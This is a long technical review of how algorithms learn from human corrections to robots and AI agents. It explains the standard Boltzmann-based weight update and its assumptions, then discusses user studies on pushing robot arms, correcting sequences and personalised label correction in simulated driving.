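# How people correct robots and AI agents: what user studies show

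## What correction-learning algorithms assume about people

A correction is any act by which a person changes what a robot or an AI agent is doing or is about to do. People correct a robot arm by pushing it, a self-driving car by taking the wheel, a remote robot by setting a new waypoint, and a coding agent by interrupting it with a message. Learning from corrections is the branch of machine learning that uses such acts as training data. It aims to change how the robot behaves afterwards, so that the person doesn't have to make the same correction again. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, lists human takeover among the established ways to train a robot by imitation. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a robot model whose training data can include human interventions that show how to recover from its earlier mistakes.

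Corrections differ from two older kinds of teaching, demonstrations and ratings. In a demonstration, a person performs the whole task and the robot imitates it. In a rating, a person scores something the robot has already done. A correction shows better behaviour, as a demonstration does, but it covers only part of the task and starts from wherever the robot had got to. The person also chooses when to correct. A correction therefore provides information through both the intervention, meaning the decision to step in, and what the person does next.

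*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes all these kinds of teaching as choices from different sets of options. Someone giving a demonstration chooses among all possible paths, someone pushing an arm chooses among all possible pushes, and someone with a hand on the off switch chooses between pressing it and doing nothing. The set of options affects what a learner can conclude from the choice. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a room with a rug. A demonstration that goes around the rug shows that the rug is bad and the goal is good, since the person could have gone anywhere. A push that moves the robot's path off the rug shows only that the rug is bad, because every path the person could have produced by pushing ends at the same goal.

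An algorithm that learns from corrections has to assume something about how people make them. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup high above a table and someone pushes it down by ten centimetres. They may want the cup at that height, they may have wanted to lower it by thirty centimetres but managed only ten, or they may have meant to steer it away from a laptop and lowered it by accident. The recorded motion is the same in all three cases, so inferring what the person wants requires a model of how people with different wishes would push. Jeon and colleagues warn that if this model is wrong, learning may leave the robot with a worse objective than a designer could have written by hand.

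### The standard model and its update

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) describe the standard model in full, using the example of a robot arm carrying a cup. They write the person's objective as a reward function that scores each path. The score is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as the cup's distance from the table or from the person's body. The robot is given the features but has to learn the weights.

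A push acts at one moment, while the reward function scores whole paths. So the algorithm first spreads the push smoothly along the robot's planned path, with the two ends held in place, and takes the resulting curve as the path the person would have preferred. The model then gives the probability that a person with certain weights in mind would choose that corrected path:

P(corrected path) ∝ exp( reward of corrected path − λ × squared distance between corrected path and robot's path )

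This is a Boltzmann-rational model, in which people mostly choose what scores well but sometimes choose something worse, and the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its score. The second term penalizes effort, which increases the further a person moves the arm from its plan, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

A small example shows how the reward and effort terms interact. Suppose a person can do nothing, push the path one unit, or push it two units, for rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5. With λ at 0.2, the effort costs are 0, 0.2 and 0.8, so the net scores are 0, 0.8 and 0.7. The model then predicts no push 19 percent of the time, the small push 42 percent and the large push 38 percent. If λ doubles to 0.4, the large push drops to 24 percent, below no push at 27 percent.

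Psychologists and economists have long used the Boltzmann formula to model human choices. Jeon and colleagues also justify it with a derivation. If all one knows is that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available, the Boltzmann formula gives the distribution that assumes the least beyond that. Their version adds a number, β, for how reliably the person picks the better option, and a wider margin means a lower β.

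To learn, the robot looks for the weights that make the observed corrections most probable. Losey and colleagues get there in a few steps. They treat the corrections as independent of one another once the weights are fixed, so the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. Each probability has a denominator that sums over every path the person might have chosen, and no robot can compute that sum in the middle of a push. They replace it with an approximation centred on the robot's own path. For each correction this leaves the reward of the corrected path, minus the reward of the robot's path, minus the effort penalty. They then add a penalty for straying far from the starting weights, take the derivative with respect to the weights and set it to zero. Because the reward is just weights times features, the derivative of the reward difference is the difference in features, and the result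 is a one-line rule:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the robot's path)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one correction moves the weights. If the corrected path brings the cup closer to the table than the planned path would have, the robot raises the weight on closeness to the table. It then plans a new path with the new weights and continues.

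The effort penalty drops out of the update because it depends on the two paths and on λ but not on the weights, so its derivative with respect to the weights is zero. A push that took great effort and one that took almost none therefore produce the same update, provided they result in the same path. This follows from the approximation, not from the model itself. If, in a single dimension, moving the path by x earns a reward of w × x and carries an effort penalty of λ × x², the most likely push is x = w / 2λ. A learner that kept the exact denominator would then estimate the weight as 2λx. For a person who finds pushing twice as effortful, it would infer a preference twice as strong from the same ten centimetres, whereas the one-line rule makes no such adjustment.

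For example, suppose the only feature is closeness to the table, and its weight starts at 0 and should reach 0.9. If α is 0.5 and each push raises the feature by 0.6, each push adds 0.3 to the weight. The robot plans a lower path after each push, and after two pushes the weight is 0.6. If the person then stops, the weight stays at 0.6, because without a push the corrected path is the same as the robot's path, so their features are equal and the update is zero. A third push would have brought the weight to 0.9. The person may have stopped because the height was acceptable, their arm was tired, they looked away, or the cup had nearly arrived, and the data would be the same in each case.

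### Seven assumptions

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies three assumptions in earlier work on learning from corrections: people correct only when the robot departs far enough from the goal, they can tell accurately whether a correction is necessary, and they trade precision against physical effort. These correspond to the first three entries below. The other four come from the algorithms' calculations.

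1. People step in when, and only when, the fault exceeds a fixed threshold.
2. Silence means approval.
3. A correction is a near-optimal improvement for its effort.
4. Every changed feature was meant.
5. Corrections are independent of one another and of history.
6. People do not differ or change over time.
7. Corrections are literal, not exaggerated.

No algorithm needs all seven, and several researchers drop one by leaning harder on another.

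*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) shows the fixed threshold most clearly. It builds on DAgger, in which an expert labels the right action in the situations that the learner's own behaviour leads to. In the human-gated version, a driver watches the car and takes over when it leaves what Kelly and colleagues call the permitted set, the states that the driver judges safe. Once the car is back inside the set, the driver hands control back to the policy, the rule by which the car chooses its actions. The training data come only from the driver's recoveries.

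Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, represent the boundary as a number, an acceptance threshold. Their teacher corrects a small simulated car whenever its error exceeds the threshold and otherwise accepts the action. They tried five thresholds between 0 and 1 on a route where the car should keep away from stairs and chairs. The car learned to do so with low thresholds, but with high ones it simply followed the line on the floor because the teacher stopped correcting it too soon, much as in the worked example. Their teachers were computer programs, so the experiment shows how a threshold affects a learner but doesn't test whether people have one.

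If people always step in when something is wrong, then any stretch without a correction must have been fine. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) bases its reward signal on this assumption. The step just before an intervention gets −1, every other step gets 0, and the robot learns to act so that nobody intervenes. A missed correction, meaning a failure that the person saw or could have seen coming and let happen, therefore scores 0, the same as flawless behaviour. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) likewise assumes that uncorrected behaviour was already good enough. The one-line rule is more cautious and learns nothing from the absence of a correction. An algorithm that treats that absence as approval would count the missing third push as evidence for the path planned at 0.6.

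In exchange, Luo and colleagues avoid the third assumption. The one-line rule requires the corrected path to be better than the robot's and close to the best the person could do for the effort. HG-DAgger requires even more, because it trains the policy to copy the expert's actions. Luo and colleagues argue that spotting a mistake is easier than fixing it well. For instance, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision isn't demonstrating good driving, and the policy should learn to avoid getting into that position.

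In simulation, RLIF could do without good corrections but depended on good timing. On a walking task, the simulated expert scored about 20 on a scale where 100 is the reference level. HG-DAgger, which copies the expert's corrections, reached 12. RLIF reached 103 when the expert stepped in with 95 percent probability whenever its own action was better than the robot's by a fixed margin, but only 19 when the expert stepped in at random. RLIF also worked on a real robot arm, which learned to insert a peg in about 20 minutes with a human expert at the controls. This result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about how untrained people time their interventions.

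Others weaken the third assumption. Schmittle and colleagues require only that feedback be a step in the right direction. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assumes that the person prefers the corrected behaviour to what it replaced, but not that it is the best possible. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) goes further and never uses the human's movement as a target. It uses corrections to find which combinations of joint movements are worth adjusting, and the robot then learns how to adjust them from success at the task. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that no earlier work had checked the effort half of the assumption, that people trade precision against effort.

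The fourth assumption, which follows from the subtraction, is that people intend every change their correction makes. The one-line rule updates every feature that differs between the two paths, which Losey and colleagues call all-at-once learning. In the cup example, suppose each downward push also moves the cup slightly towards the person, raising a second feature, closeness to the body, by 0.2. The person does not care about closeness, so its weight should stay at 0. After two pushes the weight is 0.2, and the robot now favours paths that bring the cup nearer to the person. Losey and colleagues propose a one-at-a-time rule, which updates only the feature that changed most, and they compared the two rules in a user study. In the example, the one-at-a-time rule would leave the weight on closeness at 0, but it assumes that people try to change one thing at a time.

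Multiplying the probabilities in the derivation assumes that the corrections are independent. Jeon and colleagues make the same assumption when they combine different kinds of feedback, such as a demonstration followed by a correction. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) shows how this assumption can mislead. Two robot arms carry a bag of groceries, and a person can push only one arm at a time. They push the first arm away from an obstacle, which squeezes the bag, and then move the second arm to relieve the squeeze. Taken alone, the first push suggests that the person wants the bag squeezed. Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence by adding up the reward of each intermediate path, with less weight on earlier ones, and subtracting the total effort. In their user experiments, this worked better than learning from each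 push separately. However, the method still considers only corrections and ignores how often the robot had failed before, which might make a person quicker or slower to step in.

Most of these methods also describe people with a single set of numbers. Kelly and colleagues log how uncertain the car's policy was at each takeover, average the last quarter of the log, and use the result as one safety threshold. Korkmaz and Bıyık use one constant for the burden of stepping in. Wang pooled 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a pick-and-place arm and fitted shared models to them, with the same noise level for everyone. Only Wang's case was tested directly, and most of the models did about as well on people absent from the training data as on people whose other corrections were in it. This gives pooling some support, but the experiment had a correct goal for every movement, so participants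 had little room to want different things. Finding no significant difference between groups also does not show that individuals are alike. The assumption that people stay the same over time is even weaker. Kelly and colleagues note that people adapt, and may over-correct, when control keeps switching between them and a machine, which is why their method gives the driver uninterrupted control.

The last assumption is about motive. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal person, who just acts on the objective, from a pedagogic one, who acts to make the objective clear to a learner. The one-line rule assumes the person is literal. If the person in the worked example pushed twice as hard to make the point, each push would add 0.6, and after two pushes the weight would be 1.2 instead of 0.9.

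Milli and Dragan nevertheless argue that the literal reading is the safer mistake. They prove that a robot that takes a teacher literally does at least as well as one that looks for teaching in someone who is merely acting. A literal robot is by definition the best match for a literal person, so switching to the pedagogic reading cannot help with that person, and someone who adapts their behaviour to teach a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person would. They also tested both readings on data from 60 people who had walked a character across coloured tiles, some only to score points and some also to teach an onlooker. The literal reading was more accurate for the first group and slightly more accurate even for those trying to teach, though the latter difference was not significant.

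Those were demonstrations, and the learner only had to pick one of eight possible objectives, so an exaggerated demonstration could still indicate the right one. But under the one-line rule, the size of the push determines how much the weight changes, so an exaggerated correction moves the weight past its target.

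## Pushing a cup-carrying robot arm: unintended changes

The one-line rule treats every feature change caused by a push as intentional. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, examined this assumption with a real robot arm that carried a cup. The arm has seven joints, so someone who pushes its hand down to lower the cup can easily also turn the wrist and tilt the cup.

In their first study, *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues tested whether learning from pushes saves people work. They did not yet look for unintended changes. According to Losey and colleagues' fuller account, ten people corrected three faults: the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or carried it over a laptop. All ten came from the Berkeley community and had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. They did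 each task twice with a robot that updated its weights after every push, and twice with one that yielded like a spring and then returned to its original path.

Participants had to push the learning robot much less, using less force and spending less time in contact with the arm, and its path was closer to the intended one. They rated the learning robot 5.10 and the other robot 1.25 on a seven-point scale where a higher score means less effort. However, they did not find the learning robot more predictable, and one participant had the impression that a hard enough push made it switch to doing the task correctly.

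So the update can save people work, but this study shows little about accidental changes, because the robot had only one weight to adjust in each task. When the cup was too high, the robot could change the weight it gave to staying close to the table, but it had no weight for the cup's angle. A participant could have tilted the cup with every push without affecting what the robot learned.

### Lowering the cup without tilting it

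A follow-up study in 2018 gave the robot separate weights for the cup's height and its angle. According to the paper's abstract, "real users do not provide optimal corrections" (reproduced in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave*, a 2018 news item from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI). Twelve people took part, eleven of them with technical backgrounds. In one task the arm carried the cup at the right angle but too high. In the other, both the height and the angle were wrong.

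Participants worked with two versions of the robot. One used all-at-once learning (the one-line rule), and the other used one-at-a-time learning, which updates only the feature that the push changed most. The researchers told participants which version they were using and how the two differed, but did not tell them to correct one thing at a time.

Losey and colleagues derive the one-at-a-time rule from the idea of a perfect push. If someone wants to change only the weight on height, a perfect push would alter the path in the same way as replanning it with a slightly different height weight. In principle, the robot could calculate this ideal change for each feature and pick the feature whose ideal change best matches the actual one. That takes too long during a push, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. Under that assumption, the best match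 is the feature that changed most. They first put all features on a common scale so that changes in height and angle can be compared.

Suppose someone who only wants to lower the cup pushes the arm twice, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first push raises closeness to the table by 0.6 and tilt by 0.2, and the second raises them by 0.2 and 0.3. All-at-once learning adds 0.4 to the weight on closeness and 0.25 to the weight on tilt, which should not have changed. One-at-a-time learning adds 0.3 to the weight on closeness, from the first push, and 0.15 to the weight on tilt, from the second. It learns less of the accidental tilt, but it also ignores the second push's useful increase in closeness.

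The results of the user study were mixed in a similar way. The table shows how one-at-a-time learning compared with all-at-once learning.

| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between the final weights and the true ones | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Distance from the table on the final learned path | Worse | Better |
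| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Losey and colleagues suggest that one-at-a-time learning helps more as the teaching task gets harder, but they don't explain why it did worse on height when only the height was wrong. One possible explanation, based on the example, is that the robot learned nothing about height whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it. The measure is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether the cup ended up too high or too low.

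When both features were wrong, the match between all-at-once learning's weights and the true ones dipped partway through the task. Losey and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had accidentally taught the robot something wrong and then had to undo it.

They measured such mistakes by counting how often a weight moved away from its true value. One-at-a-time learning made significantly fewer of these wrong updates for both height and angle, partly because it updates only one weight at each step of a push. All-at-once learning can update both, so for the same pushes, one-at-a-time learning can never make more wrong updates. The lower count therefore doesn't mean that people pushed more accurately. The errors that all-at-once learning made are more informative about people, since a weight can only move the wrong way if the corrected path changed that feature the wrong way. Even then,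 the way the algorithm spreads a push along the rest of the path may have caused some of the errors.

The questionnaire provides more direct evidence of undoing. Participants rated statements about problems such as having to re-teach the robot something it had started off doing well, or making corrections just to fix the effects of earlier ones. They reported significantly less undoing with one-at-a-time learning, but they knew which rule the robot was using, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. They felt no more successful with one-at-a-time learning, and they didn't use measurably less force or time.

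A simulation had suggested that undoing unintended changes would take extra effort. Losey and colleagues programmed a simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body when trying to lower it. This person corrected the all-at-once robot in 5.24 time steps on average and the one-at-a-time robot in 3.56. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two rules gave identical results. The user study had only twelve participants, so it could have missed a modest reduction in effort.

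A push that repairs the effect of an earlier push depends on what the robot has just learned as well as on what the person wants, so undoing also conflicts with the assumption that corrections are independent of history.

Neither study shows how people would correct a robot if left to themselves. The researchers chose the objective because they couldn't observe each participant's preferences and needed a known standard for scoring the robot. Before each task, they showed participants the path the robot would take and the path it should take. In the first study, they also asked participants to interact with the robot as little as possible. A short push may reflect these instructions, so the data don't show how much effort people would choose to make or how large a fault they would accept.

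Participants could also tell when to stop pushing, because the arm resisted them while its plan differed from where they were pushing it, and they could feel when the plan changed. Losey and colleagues deliberately kept this resistance, since without it people could not easily tell whether the robot needed another correction. People who correct a robot through a screen can't feel this resistance.

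### Pushes about something the robot has no feature for

One-at-a-time learning still assumes that the robot has a feature for whatever the person wants to change. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which it doesn't. A person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also brings the cup closer to the table, so the robot learns to carry it lower. Updating only the feature that changed most does not help, because the relevant feature is not among those the robot can update.

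Their solution is to check whether an easier push would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. If so, the person was probably trying to do something else. In an extended version of the work, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this into an estimate of β, the number in the Boltzmann model that represents how reliably a person picks the better option:

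β = k / ( 2λ × (effort of the actual push − effort of the easiest equivalent push) )

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, λ is the weight of the effort penalty, and effort is the square of the push's size. The estimate does not depend on the person's objective, because all pushes that produce the same features have the same reward. The reward therefore cancels out, and only the effort remains.

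For example, suppose a person can push down or sideways, so k is 2, and λ is 1. Pushing 2 units down and 1 unit sideways takes an effort of 5. Pushing 2 units straight down would have lowered the cup just as far with an effort of 4. The difference is 1, so β is 1. If the person instead pushes 2 units down and 5 sideways, the effort is 29, the difference is 25, and β falls to 0.04, which suggests that the person was probably not trying to lower the cup.

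To decide what counts as a low value of β, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from twelve people. Each person made one correction per run and was told to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or its angle. The robot did not learn during these runs. Afterwards, Bobu and colleagues calculated β as if the robot had various subsets of the features. When the robot lacked the feature the person was correcting, β was close to zero. When it had the feature, β was significantly higher on average but varied widely, which they attribute to differences in how well people made their corrections. Even pushes meant to correct a missing feature noticeably changed the features the robot did have, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people didn't intend.

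The robot uses these data to convert β into a probability that the push concerned a feature it has, and scales its weight update accordingly. At a probability of 1 it applies the full one-line rule, and at 0 it leaves its weights unchanged.

Another twelve people, ten with technical backgrounds, then tried the method on the arm. They corrected the cup's height or angle, and the robot either had the relevant feature or lacked it. The new method kept the robot significantly closer to the desired path than the ordinary rule did when the feature was missing, but the two performed about the same when it was present. Unlike the participants in the one-at-a-time study, these people did not know how the methods worked, but they also reported less unintended learning with the new one. The researchers had told them to correct any unwanted side effects when the feature was missing, so the study doesn't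 show how often people would do this on their own.

The method protects what the robot already does well, but it cannot teach the robot the missing feature. It also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a poor model of how people push. The robot may therefore mistake an awkward push for a correction of something it has no feature for, and learn less from that person.

Bobu and colleagues asked a separate group to demonstrate moving the arm while keeping the cup close to the table, and the results show how easily sensible behaviour can score poorly under such a model. Most people lowered the cup gradually, in a smooth motion. But the robot's feature added up the distance from the table at every point on the path, so the highest-scoring motion was to lower the cup to table height immediately and keep it there. People who had understood the task were therefore rated as poor demonstrators.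 Combining all twelve demonstrations still led the robot to the right objective, but a single demonstration was often not enough.

A robot that can learn new features can also learn spurious ones. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants corrected a robot over five stages using language and demonstrations. The new method kept performing well once it had learned the objective, while the comparison methods got worse as they accumulated spurious features. As in the Berkeley studies, participants saw the robot's current path alongside a goal path, so the experiment tests learning from imperfect corrections but doesn't show what people would have corrected unprompted.

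### Corrections that make sense only together

A person may also knowingly cause a side effect and plan to fix it with the next push. This happens in Li and colleagues' grocery-bag task, where moving one robot arm squeezes the bag until the person moves the other arm too. Nine people corrected the two arms in person, five times each, and the robot had to infer which of three objectives they had in mind.

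Learning from each push separately identified the right objective in 31 percent of cases, slightly below the 33 percent expected from guessing. Comparing only the original path with the final corrected one reached 53 percent. Scoring the whole sequence of corrections reached 82 percent. This method calculates in advance the best sequence of corrections a person could make for each possible objective, then measures how close the actual sequence comes to each.

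When the robot treated pushes as independent, further corrections could make its estimate of the objective worse. Sometimes it first rated the correct objective as the most likely, then rated another higher after more pushes, because it treated each squeeze or stretch of the bag as evidence against the correct one.

The final path was also misleading, because people could not fix everything. The arms stayed clear of obstacles in some stretches and held the bag properly in others, but they did not have to do both in any one stretch. Li and colleagues tested this further with 15 people who used arrow keys to correct simulated robots in a web browser. The final path was about as informative as the whole sequence for one robot, but much less informative for two robots that had to stay in formation.

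These results are strong evidence against treating every correction as independent, at least when one correction temporarily makes something else worse. But the experiment deliberately created that situation by letting people correct only one robot at a time. Li and colleagues also showed participants the desired path and asked them to minimise their effort. It remains unclear how often people make such connected corrections in ordinary use.

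### How people respond to different errors

*Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, by Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons at Pennsylvania State University, included motions that contained no error, whereas the Berkeley and grocery-bag studies always gave people something to correct. Eight people aged 18 to 35 supervised a robot arm as it put a peg in a hole, poured foam balls into a basket, and drew and erased a square on a whiteboard. The robot sometimes did the task correctly and at other times took an unnecessarily long route, failed at the task, or made a safety error, such as hitting an obstacle or moving towards the participant.

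The researchers showed the correct motion once before each task, explained what errors to expect, and then presented each version of the motion eight times in random order. Participants could push the arm or press an emergency stop. Pang and colleagues expected people to respond to safety errors sooner, with more force and for longer.

The type of error had little effect on how long people pushed. It made a significant difference only in the peg task, and people did not spend significantly less time correcting a correct motion than a faulty one in any task. The force they used did vary with the type of error, but they sometimes pushed harder on a correct motion than on one that would have failed. These unnecessary corrections contradict the assumption that people step in only when something is wrong.

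Pang and colleagues suggest that participants had come to expect errors and did not trust the robot to avoid them. The study was designed so that four out of five motions in the peg and pouring tasks, and three out of four in the drawing task, contained an error. Someone who has learned to expect errors in most motions may reasonably start pushing before seeing one. People might make far fewer unnecessary corrections to a robot that usually succeeds.

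The force measurements are also hard to interpret. The arm behaved like a spring with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, so holding it ten centimetres off its path took about 30 newtons. A hard push may mean that the person thought the error was serious, or only that they had to move the arm further. The reported p-values for force are as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁶. Eight people could produce such a value only if the analysis treated their repeated trials as separate observations, so the p-values overstate how certain the differences are.

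Participants typically started pushing two to four seconds after an error began, and reacted sooner to safety errors than to task failures. Part of this delay may be the time an error took to become visible, since the researchers counted from the moment the robot first left the correct path. An algorithm that treats the absence of a correction as approval would still learn that the faulty motion during those seconds was acceptable. Penalising only the step just before an intervention, as Luo and colleagues do, would also miss the start of the error. At ten steps per second, a three-second delay means the error began 30 steps before the intervention.

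People's behaviour also changed during the study. They pushed the robot that learned from their pushes little in the first two trials, possibly because they were watching how it moved. They then pushed it more, but in most tasks the time they spent pushing fell between the third and eighth trials. A model with one fixed set of numbers for each person could not represent either change.

Pang and colleagues used the delay to improve learning. In a second experiment, the robot treated the corrected path as an example of what to do and the motion just before the push as an example of what not to do. It learned to carry a cup upright from one demonstration and four corrections, and adding the negative examples reduced the error in the cup's angle by about 20 percent compared with using the corrected paths alone. The improvement on a whiteboard-cleaning task was slight.

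## Correcting a simulated car with a steering wheel: too much, too little, too early, too late

People who label a learner's actions for DAgger often get no response to their corrections, whereas people who push a robot arm can feel how it responds. In the driving version, the learner drives a simulated car while a person turns a steering wheel to the angle they think is right. The wheel doesn't steer the car, but the computer stores each angle as a label for what the car's camera shows at that moment. After the drive, the learner retrains on all the labels so far and drives again. The person labels the entire drive, so they never have to decide when to step in, but they can still turn the wheel too far or not far enough, and too early or too late.

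Part of the difficulty is that ordinary driving depends on feedback. A driver turns the wheel slightly, sees how the car reacts and adjusts. Someone labelling a learner's drive might turn the wheel by the right amount, see the car continue towards an obstacle, and turn it further.

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes errors in both the size and the timing of corrections made while training a small drone to fly among trees. The pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but had trouble judging how sharply it should turn. The researchers gave the pilot partial feedback by adding a line to the camera image that moved with the joystick. The pilot also had to react to the drone's unexpected turns, so the labels could come late. HG-DAgger avoids these problems by giving the driver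 real control of the car.

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, measured how much such difficulties matter. Ten Berkeley students familiar with robotics taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then gave 40 more and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts. To label an attempt, they watched it on video at half speed and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved. The robots that learned from extra demonstrations succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and those that learned from labels about 40 percent.

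Poor labels are one possible reason. Another is that the robot's mistakes took it into unusual situations, where the right movement may have been harder to learn. To examine the labels separately, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to control the arm themselves and then reproduce their own movements with the labelling tool. The correlation between the original and reproduced movements was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. The robot's mistakes can't explain this mismatch, because the students were labelling their own movements.

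However, correlation does not measure scale. Someone who labelled every movement at exactly twice its real size would have a perfect correlation of 1. The low figures suggest that the students were inconsistent or mistimed their labels, but do not show whether anyone habitually exaggerated.

### Learning how each person errs

In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) assume that people make predictable labelling errors that carry over from one task to another. If so, an algorithm can learn a person's errors on tasks where the right answers are known, then correct for them on tasks where they aren't.

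Participants had to teach a simulated car to reach a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. All participants first labelled 16 prerecorded drives, called calibration tasks, believing that a learner was driving. The first four were for practice. Only some of the drives reached the ball. At each moment of a drive, a path planner found a route from the car's position to the ball, and a controller calculated the steering angle needed to follow it. This angle served as the right answer.

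MIND MELD then uses a neural network to correct the labels:

1. The network takes in the person's labels from shortly before to shortly after a given moment, along with a personal vector, a short list of numbers that represents how that person errs.
2. It predicts the gap between the person's label and the right answer.
3. Another part of the network tries to recover the personal vector from the labels and the predicted gap. Training improves this recovery, which forces the vector to contain information about the person's errors.
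4. For a new person, the algorithm starts with the average vector of earlier participants. It keeps the network fixed and adjusts only the vector until the predicted gaps match the real ones on the calibration tasks.
5. On a new task, it uses the predicted gaps to shift the person's labels before the learner trains on them.

Because the network that corrects the labels doesn't receive the camera image, it can't determine whether a particular turn was meant to avoid an obstacle, though it can learn that a person tends to turn late.

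### Two kinds of error

*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) reports that people in an earlier pilot study differed in how far they turned the wheel and when. Some over-corrected and others under-corrected, and some turned late while others anticipated and turned early. The researchers measured both tendencies with dynamic time warping, which aligns two signals even when one runs ahead of the other.

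For example, suppose the right steering angles over five seconds are 0, 90, 90, 0 and 0 degrees, and a person supplies 0, 0, 120, 120 and 0. Compared second by second, the errors are 0, −90, +30, +120 and 0, which looks erratic. Shifting the person's signal one second earlier to align it with the right one shows that the person is one second late and turns the wheel 30 degrees too far.

*Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction* (Schrum, 2023) gives four real examples of how people corrected the car. One person turned the wheel 34 degrees too far on average and was 0.86 seconds late. Another turned it 32 degrees too little and was 1.7 seconds late. A third turned it 127 degrees too far and was one second early, and a fourth was close to correct in both angle and timing. Schrum chose these cases to illustrate the method, so they don't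 show how common each style is.

The researchers, not the algorithm, chose the two dimensions, based on what they had seen. They then checked whether the personal vectors reflected them. Among the 34 people in the pilot study, the vectors correlated with both tendencies at about 0.7 in absolute value. Among the 118 people in the main study, the correlations were weaker, at 0.47 for over- or under-correction and 0.49 for timing. The vectors were also related to how fast people turned the wheel and, weakly, to how much experience they had with video games.

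### How much the labels and the learner improved

In the pilot paper, MIND MELD improved labels by 61 percent on calibration tasks and 55 percent on unseen tasks. Both figures come from simulated people, whom the researchers programmed to over- or under-correct and, in some cases, to correct too early or too late. The main study also reports a figure of 55 percent, but it comes from real people.

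| Who supplied the labels | Where the improvement was measured | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | Calibration tasks | 61% |
| Simulated people | Unseen tasks | 55% |
| 34 people in the pilot study | A calibration task held out of training | 63% |
| 76 people whose labels trained the network | Calibration tasks | 55% |
| 42 new people | Calibration tasks | 37.6% |

The 37.6 percent figure is the best guide to what a new user could expect, because the network had not trained on those people's labels. But it applies to the calibration tasks that the algorithm used to fit their vectors. The researchers had no right answers for the next task, so they judged MIND MELD there by how well the car drove.

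In that task, the 42 new participants, mostly students, taught the car a harder route with more obstacles and turns. Each trained three learners in random order. One used behaviour cloning, in which the learner imitates demonstrations of the person driving, one used ordinary DAgger, and one used DAgger with labels that MIND MELD had corrected. All three started from the same demonstration. Hedlund-Botti writes on a web page about the project, also titled *MIND MELD*, that participants taught each learner for 12 trials.

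The MIND MELD car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as the DAgger car and 2.6 times as often as the behaviour-cloning car. On average, it ended a drive 20.4 simulator units from the ball, compared with 24.8 for DAgger and 28.2 for behaviour cloning. DAgger did better than behaviour cloning, whereas Laskey and colleagues had found that labels did worse than demonstrations. Imperfect labels evidently don't always cancel out the benefit of training on the learner's own mistakes.

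MIND MELD had a larger advantage over DAgger with people who labelled late, although the correlation was modest, at 0.36. Schrum and colleagues had expected a similar advantage with people who greatly over-corrected, but they report the relationship only for timing. Late labels harm DAgger because the learner pairs each label with the camera image from the same moment. If a person turns the wheel a second late, the learner associates the turn with the image from a second after the car should have turned.

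To find out how much the personal vector contributed, Schrum corrected each participant's labels with another person's vector, chosen at random, and retrained the car. The average distance rose significantly, from 20.4 to 22.2, but stayed below DAgger's 24.8, so about 60 percent of the gain over DAgger remained. This suggests that much of what the network learned applies to people in general, and that knowing the individual adds a smaller benefit. The split is approximate because participants had supplied their labels while watching cars that learned from a different set of corrected labels.

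Participants also rated MIND MELD as less work than DAgger, although they did the same thing with both. The difference remained when Schrum removed the questions about performance and frustration. People's ratings of effort may therefore depend on how well the learner does as well as on the work itself.

### Teaching people to correct better

MIND MELD corrects people's labels without telling them, so people may keep the same habits. This would cause trouble if they later taught a robot that couldn't compensate for them. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) instead has the robot tell people how to improve.

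Schrum's thesis describes the method and its three experiments in detail. The researchers retrained the network so that the position of a person's vector reflects how much they over- or under-correct and how early or late they do it. They then calculated an ideal labeller's vector and measured how far each person was from it in amount and timing. The robot bases its advice on how a person's distance compares with those of 76 earlier participants. It tells people in the best quarter that their feedback is good. It tells over-correctors in the worst quarter that they are over-correcting a lot and should turn the wheel a lot less.

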